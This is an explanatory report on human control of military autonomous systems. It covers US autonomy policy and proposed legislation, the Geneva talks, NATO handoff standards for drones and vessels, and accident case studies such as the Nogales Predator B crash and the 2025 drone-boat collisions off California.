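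His point about deliberate incidents applies especially to the patrol, because an enemy who knew how the warship's software ranked threats could send a fishing boat towards the ship in a way that made it look like an attacker. Finding that weakness takes time and people who try to fool the system.

The two sides are partly arguing about different delays, since months spent approving a software purchase may protect nobody but a month of adversarial testing might save a boat's crew. The memorandum requires testing and does not order the Pentagon to weaken the senior review. Until the new directive is public, though, it is impossible to know which delays the department has cut.

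### What Congress may put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing much of Directive 3000.09 into statute through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. A defense secretary, who can now rewrite the directive, would then need Congress to change those rules. The committee approved its draft of the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

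Liang reports that the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and specify more of what it requires. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data and be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also write the senior review into law, create a repository of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

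As Liang describes it, the supervision requirement might exclude weapons that the directive would allow. For example, a missile that flies beyond radio range and then chooses a target could pass a senior review today, but it is hard to see how an operator could supervise it or take manual control. Whether the requirement excluded such weapons would depend largely on whether the final wording made exceptions.

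The House draft is less detailed and would leave more of the choices to the Pentagon. It would direct the department to update its policy while considering many of the same issues. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, after Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Democrats in both chambers were objecting to the war in Iran, so the votes are weak evidence of how much support the autonomy provisions have.

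Congress was still negotiating a final version on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). If Congress drops the provisions this year, they may well return. The Senate language largely follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee when Democrats take over in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

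### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive applies to weapon systems, and CSIS argues that these should include the software that directs drones and missiles as well as the weapons themselves. Such software can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike, and CSIS expects that it will soon do so without a person in the loop. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere.

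In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg effectively made the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting program, the backbone of CJADC2, according to CSIS. If Maven or a similar system began choosing targets and sending them to missile batteries that fired automatically, reviewers who examined only the missile would miss the system that selected the targets.

CSIS's definition handles that case well, but the paper would also include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. It would also cover software that only recommends targets, although the directive already allows ranking and cueing in a semi-autonomous weapon when an operator makes the selection. Reviewing all this software would be slow, which CSIS does not want.

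The Just Security article recommends a smaller revision that clarifies the existing classes and explains how they apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. The current definitions are probably mostly sufficient if officials apply them to the whole chain from sensor to weapon and look for the point where a person last selected a target. If no person selected the target, the chain is autonomous, whichever part contains the software.

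### "Meaningful human control" and the Geneva conference

In the international debate, the usual alternative to the American standard is "meaningful human control". The two phrases are equally ambiguous, according to Just Security. Still, "control" suggests something that continues after a weapon is switched on, while a commander can exercise judgment beforehand and then lose all contact with the weapon. The captain who authorizes twenty minutes of automatic fire has used judgment, but has control during those minutes only if someone on board can follow what the defences are doing and stop them in time.

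Governments discussed possible rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessively harmful or indiscriminate effects. Beforehand, three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Their statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. The Pentagon's definition is similar, so the dispute here was more about whether to accept binding limits on these weapons than about how to define them.

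The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

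The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result of the Geneva talks a "significant achievement", while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, was less positive. The result changed nothing for a commander planning a patrol. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a more concrete proposal, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. That rule could still allow automatic fire against a missile but not against the people in a boat.

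### Writing the delegation for the patrol

A commander can turn these general standards into orders for particular machines. The following table gives example orders for the invented mission. Its figures are also invented, and a real order would need input from lawyers and people who know the equipment.

| Machine | Task | Area | Duration | May do without asking | Returns to a person when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
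| Uncrewed aircraft (unarmed) | Find and film surface craft | A box of sea 40 by 20 nautical miles | Six hours | Choose its route, point its cameras, mark and report contacts | It finds a craft it cannot identify, another aircraft enters the box, or fuel reaches the reserve |
| Uncrewed vessel (unarmed) | Follow the reported boat | The same box, at least 500 metres from the boat | Three hours | Change course and speed, avoid collisions | The boat stops, turns towards the warship or sends a distress signal |
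| Warship's defences, normal setting | Track and rank possible threats | Within 10 nautical miles of the ship | The whole patrol | Track, rank and aim | It is ready to fire, every time |
| Warship's defences, automatic setting | Stop incoming missiles | Within 5 nautical miles, except over the shipping lane | 20 minutes after the captain switches it on | Fire at objects faster than 250 metres per second | A friendly aircraft enters the area, the officer stops it, or time runs out |

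When the boat turns towards the warship, the vessel alerts its operator, and the ship's defences may aim but may not fire until an officer approves. This holds even if the captain has switched on automatic fire because of a missile threat, since automatic fire is limited to targets that reach 250 metres per second, which no boat can do. The designers chose speed as the criterion because a radar can measure it. An instruction to spare "civilians" would express the captain's intention better, but the radar cannot recognize them.

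The same difficulty affects the uncrewed aircraft. It must refer any craft it cannot identify to a person, which works only if the software can detect when its identification is uncertain. If it labels a fishing boat as an attack craft with high confidence, it will not refer the boat to anyone. Both uncrewed machines are unarmed, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover them or require evidence of how often the aircraft's software mislabels boats. A commander should ask for that evidence anyway, because the label might be the main thing the warship's officer sees before approving a shot.

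Different people also have to sign different rows, because the aircraft and the vessel belong to different services. Neither service's officer should assume that a supplier can update the recognition software during the six hours. The order should specify what each machine does if its link fails. It should also replace "a person" in the last column with a post that someone fills throughout the patrol, such as the airborne controller or the officer of the watch, and name a deputy for when that person is busy.

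## Handing over control of an aircraft

A commander's orders can list everyone who may direct the patrol's uncrewed aircraft, but the shore crew still have to hand control to the airborne controller while the aircraft is flying. If the transfer goes wrong, the aircraft's height and fuel limit how long the crews have to notice and correct the mistake.

### Steps and states

When there is time, a sound handoff has six steps. Each step leaves the aircraft in a definite state, and the aircraft accepts commands from only one console throughout.

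| Step | What the crews do | State afterwards | Console the aircraft obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The airborne controller asks for the aircraft, or the shore crew offer it | Requested | Shore |
| Check | The shore crew confirm that the controller has the right to take it, a working link and time to attend to it | Cleared | Shore |
| Match | The controller sets the airborne console to agree with what the aircraft is doing | Matched | Shore |
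| Grant | The shore crew give up control | Granted | Airborne |
| Confirm | The controller sends a small command, such as a five-degree turn, sees the aircraft obey and tells the shore crew | Confirmed | Airborne |
| Release | The shore crew stop standing by and turn to other work | Released | Airborne |

Until the grant, the crews can easily abandon the handoff because the shore crew are still flying the aircraft. After the grant, someone may have to take the aircraft back, so the shore crew should stand by until the controller has confirmed.

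If the grant gives control of the aircraft to the controller without taking it from the shore crew, both can end up controlling it. For example, the shore crew might command a left turn to avoid a storm while the controller commands a right turn towards the boat. The aircraft follows whichever command arrived last, so each may think it is broken.

One of the two controllers can also be a program. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested a ground robot that could drive itself or be driven by an operator, and let both the operator and a program switch between the two modes. In simulation, this worked better than letting only the operator switch. With a physical robot, however, conflict for control between the operator and the program was a major challenge. Unlike a ground robot, most aircraft can't stop while the operator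 works out who has control.

If the shore crew release the aircraft too early, it may have no controller, because they believe the handoff is complete while the receiving controller is still waiting for it. An autopilot can hide this fault for a long time by keeping the aircraft steady until something happens that needs a decision.

The crews can also lose the aircraft even when they agree about who has control. If a setting on the airborne console differs from the aircraft's, the aircraft may switch to the console's setting as soon as the grant of control takes effect, although nobody meant to command a change.

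### NATO's levels of control

Handoffs between services or countries are harder when each has built control stations only for its own aircraft. NATO calls these closed systems "stovepipes". Its STANAG 4586 addresses the problem by standardizing the messages between control stations and uncrewed aircraft, and member countries may adopt all or part of it. The details below come from a draft of the third edition, and some may have changed in the later edition that NATO published in 2017.

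NATO defines "aircraft handover" as the transfer of an aircraft from one controlling authority to another, and "handover" alone as the transfer of an aircraft, its payload or its data link from one control station to another. The patrol's handoff from shore to air may involve only a transfer between control stations.

The standard divides what a station may do into five levels:

| Level | What the station does | Example from the patrol |
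|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receives sensor data indirectly | The warship gets the aircraft's video from the shore station |
| 2 | Receives sensor data directly from the aircraft | The warship picks up the video itself |
| 3 | Controls and monitors the payload, such as a camera | An officer on the warship points the camera |
| 4 | Controls and monitors the aircraft, except for launch and recovery | The airborne controller directs the flight |
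| 5 | Controls and monitors launch and recovery | The shore crew launch and land the aircraft |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Interoperability Levels* preserves an older version in which levels 3 to 5 each included the level below, so a station that could fly the aircraft could also work its sensors. The third-edition draft makes the levels independent, so the warship can operate the camera while the airborne controller flies the aircraft. Level 3 can also apply to each payload separately, so one station can control the camera and another the radar.

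To take control, a station sends an authorization request that identifies the station, the aircraft or payload, the level requested, and whether the request is for control or only monitoring. Software in the aircraft or on the ground replies with what the station could have and what it has been granted. This software also translates the standard messages for that type of aircraft. In some cases each control station needs new translation software before it can work with a new type of aircraft, so part of the readiness check has to happen long before takeoff.

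If another station already controls the aircraft, the software must refuse a request for control unless the requesting station asserts an override. A station keeps control until it relinquishes it, breaks the connection, or is overridden by another station while not asserting override itself. These rules prevent two stations from flying the same aircraft, but both ways of handing it over have a drawback. If the shore crew relinquish control first, the aircraft has no controller until the next request succeeds. An override by the airborne controller can avoid this gap, but the software doesn't require the shore crew's consent.

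NATO has other messages for coordinating the move of the data link and reporting the status of a handover. They matter most for an aircraft with a single directional antenna, because the antenna has to turn from the old station towards the new one and the aircraft may briefly be in contact with neither.

Under the rules, a station that controls only the camera loses it if the station that controls the aircraft asks for it. This makes sense if, for example, the pilot needs the camera to avoid a collision, but the warship could lose sight of the boat just as the boat turns to attack. The crews should agree beforehand when the airborne controller may take the camera.

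Flight and sensor control are not always separate in practice, either. The draft includes a flight mode called "Slave to Sensor". If, as the name suggests, the aircraft flies wherever its sensor needs to be, the officer pointing the camera is also at least partly steering the aircraft.

### What the messages leave to people

The authorization request identifies a station but not the person sitting at it. It has no field for the operator's training, the commander who approved the handoff or the command relationship between the two units. The NATO draft states that the standard doesn't cover operators' proficiency or define how forces should operate together. For levels 3 to 5, it assumes that someone has already arranged for a unit other than the aircraft's own to operate the aircraft or its payload.

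The request doesn't compare the two consoles' settings either. An altitude of 300 metres may mean 300 metres above the ground or above a reference based on air pressure, and confusing the two over a hill could destroy the aircraft. The draft lets a station choose among four altitude references, three kinds of speed, and true or magnetic north. Each steering command includes these choices, so the aircraft can interpret the numbers correctly. But if the shore crew say only "300 metres" over the radio, the controller might enter it against the wrong reference.

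Timing is another limit, because NATO's designers don't guarantee how quickly a standard message will arrive. They therefore expect the aircraft to do much of its own flying. An operator who sends the aircraft to a point on the map can tolerate a one-second delay, but one who flies it by hand may overcorrect. For hand flying, the draft lets designers bypass the standard connection and link the pilot's controls directly to that aircraft's software. The shore crew may therefore be able to fly the aircraft in a way that the airborne controller cannot, and the controller should know this before accepting the aircraft.

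### The crash near Nogales

US Customs and Border Protection used the Predator B, an uncrewed turboprop aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, along the Mexican border. One of them crashed early on 25 April 2006, about ten nautical miles northwest of the airport at Nogales, Arizona, and within 100 yards of a house. Nobody on the ground was hurt. The accident investigators' letter to the agency, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), traces the crash to a handoff between two consoles in the same control station. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

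A pilot employed by the manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, flew the aircraft from the first console. A Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the second. The consoles were nearly identical, but one of their levers, the condition lever, did different things depending on which console was flying:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console working the camera |
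|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. This was harmless until their console took over the flying.

AeroSafety World (2007), a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, reports that the aircraft crashed eight hours after takeoff. Before the crash, the first console locked up. The pilot phoned an instructor in a building across the ramp, then decided to switch to the second console, as the system allowed. He didn't consult the checklist at the console, which required pilots to match the levers before switching. In this case, that meant moving the second console's condition lever forward. The lever was still in the middle when the second console took control,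 so the fuel valve closed.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The second console's main display normally left out engine data because camera operators didn't use it. A lower screen showed engine faults among other highlighted warnings, in no order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault. The pilot couldn't tell whether the second console had locked up too. It hadn't, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

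The pilot sent the aircraft onto the route it was programmed to fly if it lost its data link. The aircraft was running on its battery and had already shut down its satellite link and the transponder that told air traffic controllers where it was. It then glided below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and the pilot never regained contact. The aircraft could fly the route by itself but had no program for reopening the fuel valve and restarting the engine.

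The engine stopped because the pilot had not matched the levers, and he did not understand what he had done because he got no clear confirmation. He had control of an aircraft he could probably have saved, but the displays gave him little reason to think so.

### Pilot error and console design

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station. He was allowed to fly the Predator B only with an instructor there. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A but just 27 on the Predator B, and the Predator A's console had no condition lever. The flight manual also called for a technician to take the camera operator's place and help with the checklist. A technician was present, but the pilot moved to the second console himself.

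Still, a checklist was a weak defence against a lever that could stop the engine when one console took over from another. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew had cut off the fuel while switching operating positions on the Altair, a very similar aircraft from the same manufacturer, but managed to restart the engine. Because two crews made much the same mistake, the design deserves at least as much suspicion as the pilots. The NTSB found that the lever's double function could cause an unsafe condition if crews didn't follow the proper procedures.

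The console's failure was not surprising, because a logbook recorded nine lockups in three months, including two before takeoff on the day of the accident. Staff usually dealt with them by turning the power off and on. Before this flight, they also swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles, which the NTSB noted could move an unresolved fault to the backup.

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to Customs and Border Protection. It asked the agency to:

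- require General Atomics to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns
- give pilots clear sights and sounds for critical faults, in order of urgency
- find and fix the causes of the lockups
- train pilots until they were proficient in emergency procedures
- keep a backup pilot, or someone who could provide equivalent safety, readily available
- find a way to restart the engine after the aircraft drops out of the ground antenna's line of sight.

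The recommendation about engine shutdowns didn't prescribe a particular fix. One proposed change would have blocked any transfer of control unless the two consoles' levers matched. The NTSB couldn't judge this change when it wrote its letter because the agency and the manufacturer hadn't released the details.

A block like that would probably have prevented this crash, but if the software had to read lever positions from a frozen console, it could leave the pilot unable to use either console. A safer design would compare the second console's levers with the aircraft's actual settings and show the pilot which lever to move. The aircraft could also keep its current fuel setting after the transfer until the pilot deliberately changes it.

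At Nogales, the pilot could have looked at both sets of levers and reached them within seconds. The patrol's shore crew and airborne controller would be many miles apart, connected only by radio and a data link, so they would depend much more on the consoles to detect a mismatch.

People outside the control station also need to know when a handoff has failed. Air traffic controllers contacted the Nogales pilot after the aircraft disappeared from their displays, but he didn't tell them that it had descended below its reserved airspace. Neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency, which would have alerted other pilots in the area. The NTSB recommended regular meetings between uncrewed-aircraft pilots and controllers to settle who does what when something goes wrong.

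### Aircraft that fly with crewed jets

Air forces are also developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls them collaborative combat aircraft. The person directing one might be a fighter pilot or an officer in a radar aircraft farther from the fighting. The NATO draft allows for either, since a control station can be aboard another aircraft.

Suppose the patrol gains a fighter and an armed uncrewed aircraft to accompany it. Authority over the uncrewed aircraft might then move like this:

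| Stage | Who controls the flight path | Who assigns the task | Who controls the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Shore crew | Shore crew, following the patrol plan | Nobody; the weapon is locked |
| Flight to the patrol area | Airborne controller | Airborne controller | Nobody; the weapon is locked |
| Search | Airborne controller, through an autopilot that keeps it near the fighter | Fighter pilot | Airborne controller, who may not fire without approval |
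| Attack | Airborne controller, through the same autopilot | Fighter pilot, who picks out the target | Airborne controller, after the officer with engagement authority approves |
| Return and landing | Shore crew | Shore crew | Nobody; the weapon is locked |

The fighter pilot assigns the task without taking control of the uncrewed aircraft's flight path. This saves work for a pilot who is already flying a jet, and leaves fewer handoffs that can go wrong. But the pilot must be able to trust the uncrewed aircraft to stay clear of the fighter, because someone else has to make any correction to its course.

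NATO counts weapons as payload, so a station can control a weapon at level 3 without flying the aircraft, though this does not give its operator engagement authority. The rule that favours whoever is flying also applies to weapons. If the fighter pilot took over the flight path halfway through the attack, the pilot could also take control of the missile by requesting it. A commander who wants to keep control of the weapon separate from control of the flight path would need a safeguard, such as a lock on the weapon that only the airborne controller can open.

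A public report of a weapon test with such an aircraft could be accurate and still omit most of this. If a press release said that a radar aircraft's crew "had control" when the missile was fired, the crew might have been steering the uncrewed aircraft, assigning its target, holding engagement authority or only standing ready to stop it. To judge the handoff, an outsider would need to know when each of these powers changed hands and whether a crew on the ground could have overridden everyone in the air.

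## Handing over control of a vessel

A vessel is usually easier to hand over than an aircraft. It moves more slowly, and it can stop while two crews resolve a disagreement about who has control. But it may spend weeks at sea among fishing boats and yachts, and people who have never seen its control station may tow, refuel or board it.

### Weeks at sea

The patrol's uncrewed aircraft flies for six hours, but at least five industry teams have run engines for the US Navy's uncrewed vessels through 720-hour (30-day) tests, according to NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships. If operators ashore work eight-hour watches, a 30-day mission has 90 watches and 89 changes of operator. *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported in October that a medium uncrewed vessel was deploying for the first time.

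The same console controls the vessel before and after most of these changes, so mismatched levers like those at Nogales are unlikely. The greater danger is that the new operator doesn't know something the old one knew. A relieving officer on a ship's bridge can look out of the window, but a new operator ashore has only the screen and whatever the old one remembers to mention, such as a trawler to the north that has its nets out and can't turn quickly.

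Other crews also have to work close to the vessel. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested refuelling at sea on an uncrewed ship, the USX-1 Defiant. The test included passing a line across and connecting a fuel probe, with water in place of fuel. DARPA reports that nobody boarded the Defiant during the test. During such a transfer, the refuelling ship's crew depend on the uncrewed vessel to hold its course, though its operator may be far away.

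### The lookout

The international collision regulations of 1972 apply to warships as well as merchant ships. They require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" and to avoid collisions in good time and with regard for good seamanship. Software can calculate how closely two ships will pass, but there is no formula for good seamanship.

A handoff can easily leave a vessel without even a lookout. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, between a 45-foot recreational boat and a 16-foot uncrewed boat operated by a research centre of NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The uncrewed boat's pilot was working from home. The boat was in "hold mode", which keeps it in position, and its navigation cameras were off. The recreational boat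 was travelling at about 20 knots when it hit the uncrewed boat, and the impact threw its operator to the deck with minor injuries. He had little chance of seeing the uncrewed boat, which stood one foot above the water in three-foot waves.

The pilot had put the boat in hold mode, leaving the autopilot to keep its position, but the NTSB found that nobody had adequately monitored the boat or kept a proper lookout. At 20 knots, the recreational boat took three minutes to cover its last nautical mile, which might have been enough time for an attentive pilot with working cameras to move the uncrewed boat or call a warning. The NTSB has asked the Coast Guard for national standards on how easily other boaters can detect uncrewed vessels and how those vessels avoid collisions. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reported the request on 27 October.

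One precaution is to list the jobs that a crew would do and assign each of them for every stage of the mission. For the patrol's uncrewed vessel, the list might look like this:

| Job | Under tow in harbour | Crossing open water | Following the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Towboat captain, with the vessel's engine locked off | Vessel's software | Vessel's software |
| Lookout | Towboat captain | Shore operator, using the cameras | Operator on the warship, using the cameras |
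| Answering the radio | Towboat captain | Shore operator | Operator on the warship |
| Emergency stop | Towboat captain, with a switch within reach | Shore operator | Operator on the warship, with the shore operator as backup |

### Shore, ship and software

When the shore operator passes the vessel to the warship, the two crews can follow the same steps as for an aircraft, from request to release. Passing control to the vessel's own software usually means changing the vessel's mode. The Navy's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies, has at least two modes. An operator can drive it manually or give it a target to follow by radar, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). Operators can also control several as a swarm. Anyone who takes over a swarm of eight should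 check that all eight respond to the new console, because a boat still under the old operator's control might look like part of the group on the screen.

The Navy standardizes the vessel's software and the operator's console through separate efforts. Its Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) covers only a vehicle's onboard capabilities, according to PEO USC (2024), the Navy office for uncrewed and small ships. The Common Control System covers the operator's side. Slides by PMS 406 (2020), the programme office for uncrewed maritime systems, show a similar division between common planning and control across the office's vehicles and standard interfaces for their autonomy software.

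This should let the Navy replace a vessel's navigation software without replacing the consoles. But MITRE's *Empowering Low-Cost, High-Impact Autonomous Solutions* calls UMAA a challenge as well as a solution, and the division adds work to planning a handoff. The console's record of who has control and which mode the vessel is in must match the vessel's own record, even though different teams designed the two systems. Testing each system against its own standard wouldn't prove that the records match.

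Allied navies also need standards that work across countries. NATO's STANAG 4817 provides a common architecture and standard interfaces at several levels of command, according to Janes, a defence publisher. As with the aircraft standard, countries may adopt only part of it, so two allied ships could both claim to follow it and still be unable to pass control of a vessel between them.

### The code for autonomous ships

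In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, it announced in *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports.

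Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are exempt, so none of this applies to the patrol. Navies could still borrow from it, because IMO had to work out who controls a ship with nobody aboard.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026) contains the full text. For each mode, the ship's documents should identify the autonomous and remote functions, the person or program that performs each one, and who supervises them and from where. They should also give the criteria for changing modes. A remote operations centre needs a certificate for every ship it operates, and the ship's papers list the centres that may operate it. With NATO's aircraft messages, people have to decide who has the right to take control, and for ships these certificates settle part of that question before the voyage.

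Each ship has a human master who is responsible for it in every mode and has the means to intervene. Since some modes have nobody aboard, the master can be ashore. Operators should always be ready to take over from the software, and should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation first. IMO gives no figure for ample time, which is sensible for a code that covers both small coastal ships and ocean-going ones. But someone still has to choose a figure for each ship and design its alarms around it.

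The code also covers a shore centre whose security has failed. The ship should be able to cut that centre off. The ship then enters a safe state planned in advance, or another location takes control, which can be the ship itself. The security plan should state where control will go. The patrol's commander could name the warship, but would also have to decide who may declare the shore centre compromised. Otherwise, an enemy who could fake that declaration might take the vessel from its rightful operator.

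### The 2025 accidents off California

Three sets of failures in the Navy's 2025 drone-boat tests off California became public. More than a dozen boats failed during an exercise in May, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths, according to *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation into the defence company Anduril. These details do not show whether any of the failures involved a handoff.

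On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. He declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added new procedures.

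Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. The boat was a GARC with autonomy software from L3Harris, a defence contractor. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode. Once in that mode, the boat tried to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the towboat it was tied to. This explains why it sped away, but not why it later turned back towards the capsized towboat. A second captain steered his boat between the two, and a third boat picked up the man in the water.

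Disabling a lock shouldn't by itself activate the function it was blocking, so the operator's mistake probably wasn't the only fault. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this accident and one in July resulted from a mix of human error and software failure, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. That fits the gap in Manson's account, but it comes from a single unnamed source.

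In the July test, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says video of the collision shows the second boat approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course afterwards. Reuters reported no injuries.

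After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain why, so the pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software was at fault. L3Harris defended its software's safety and said the dock operator in June was not its employee. The programmes continued after the tests. In 2026, American forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike an Iranian naval base, and a GARC took part in its first live-fire exercise.

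The June accident was a failure of handoff. Control of the boat passed from a towboat captain to the boat's own software without anyone deciding that it should, and the captain could not take it back. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of the boat's mode. These changes make a repeat less likely, but as Manson describes them, neither would let a towboat captain stop a boat already running.

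The July stall was a breakdown rather than a failed handoff. The collision is harder to classify because it isn't clear from public accounts whether software or a person was steering the second boat. If software was steering, it may have failed to detect or avoid the stalled boat, and someone watching should have taken over. If a person was steering, the boats could have collided without a failed handoff. Either way, being stationary did not make the stalled boat safe, as the Lake Erie pilot had also found.

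### Command by negation

Navies let subordinates act without asking permission long before they had software. Under command by negation, subordinates tell their superior what they are about to do, then do it unless the superior says no. The US Navy uses this method in composite warfare, where the officer in charge of a group of ships assigns separate commanders to deal with aircraft, ships and submarines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-32* contains the official doctrine on composite warfare.

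Suppose the officer responsible for surface threats reports that a helicopter is going to inspect the patrol's unidentified boat. The group's commander hears the report and says nothing, so the helicopter goes. This is faster than waiting for approval and lets the commander concentrate on the few plans that seem wrong.

An autonomous vessel with a human on the loop could work similarly. It might notify its operator that it will turn north in two minutes to follow the boat, then turn unless the operator objects. But silence counts as consent only if the operator knows what is about to happen and has time to object.

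Whoever supervises a vessel relies on its reports to know what is about to happen. A good officer has some idea of what the commander would want to hear about. This takes training, and Schaub, in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, argues that the Navy must revise its doctrine to produce leaders who can operate under mission command. Software reports only what its designers programmed it to report. If it reports every small change of course, the operator will probably stop reading the messages, but if it reports only large ones, the designers have decided which actions the operator can veto.

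Operators can have little time to respond, even at sea. The patrol's uncrewed vessel has orders to stay at least 500 metres from the boat. If it turned straight towards the boat from that distance at 22 knots, the GARC's speed, it would get there in about 44 seconds. An operator who learned of the turn only as it began would have to read the message, check the cameras, decide and send an order in that time. Two minutes' warning would make the veto much more useful, though a ship's air defences can rarely wait that long.

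Silence may also mean that the message never arrived, or that it arrived during one of those 89 watch changes. The vessel could therefore require the operator to acknowledge each announcement. Acknowledging a turn wouldn't mean approving it, so the operator could still leave the decision to the software. If the vessel received no acknowledgement, it would keep its distance from the boat and try to reach the backup operator.

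## Handing over the decision to fire

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire a missile, and nobody can undo the strike. By contrast, the patrol's uncrewed vessel can usually turn back if its operator vetoes a turn too late. Air defence crews have shared the decision to fire with computers for decades, and official inquiries have examined several of their worst mistakes.

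### From detection to launch

Between the first radar echo and the launch there are several points where a person may act. For the warship in the invented mission, they might look like this:

| Stage | Normal setting | Automatic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects an object | Crew watch | Crew watch |
| Software follows it as a numbered track | Crew watch and can correct the track | Crew watch and can correct the track |
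| Someone or something identifies it | An officer decides, with the software's suggestion | Software applies criteria the crew set earlier |
| Software ranks threats and assigns weapons | An officer can change the order | An officer can change the order, if there is time |
| Permission to fire | An officer approves or refuses | An officer can only veto |
| The missile flies | Crew can abort some types of missile | Crew can abort some types of missile |
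| Someone or something checks the result | An officer decides whether to fire again | Software may fire again at once |

Permission to fire gets the most attention in public debate, but it depends heavily on identification. An officer who believes a track is an enemy missile will nearly always approve the shot.

A ship's crew identifies aircraft partly with IFF (identification friend or foe). The ship sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or the aircraft may be an airliner without military codes. Crews therefore also consider speed, height, course and radio calls.

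### Weapons control status and firing mode

Commanders tell air defence crews how much evidence they need by setting a weapons control status. American joint doctrine has three:

- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

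Under weapons tight, a crew must leave an unidentified aircraft alone unless it threatens them, while under weapons free they may shoot it down.

The firing mode is a separate setting on the equipment, and the names of the modes vary between systems. In a manual mode, people carry out most of the steps. In a semi-automatic mode, software prepares the engagement and waits for a person to order it. In an automatic mode, the software fires at anything that meets its criteria unless someone stops it.

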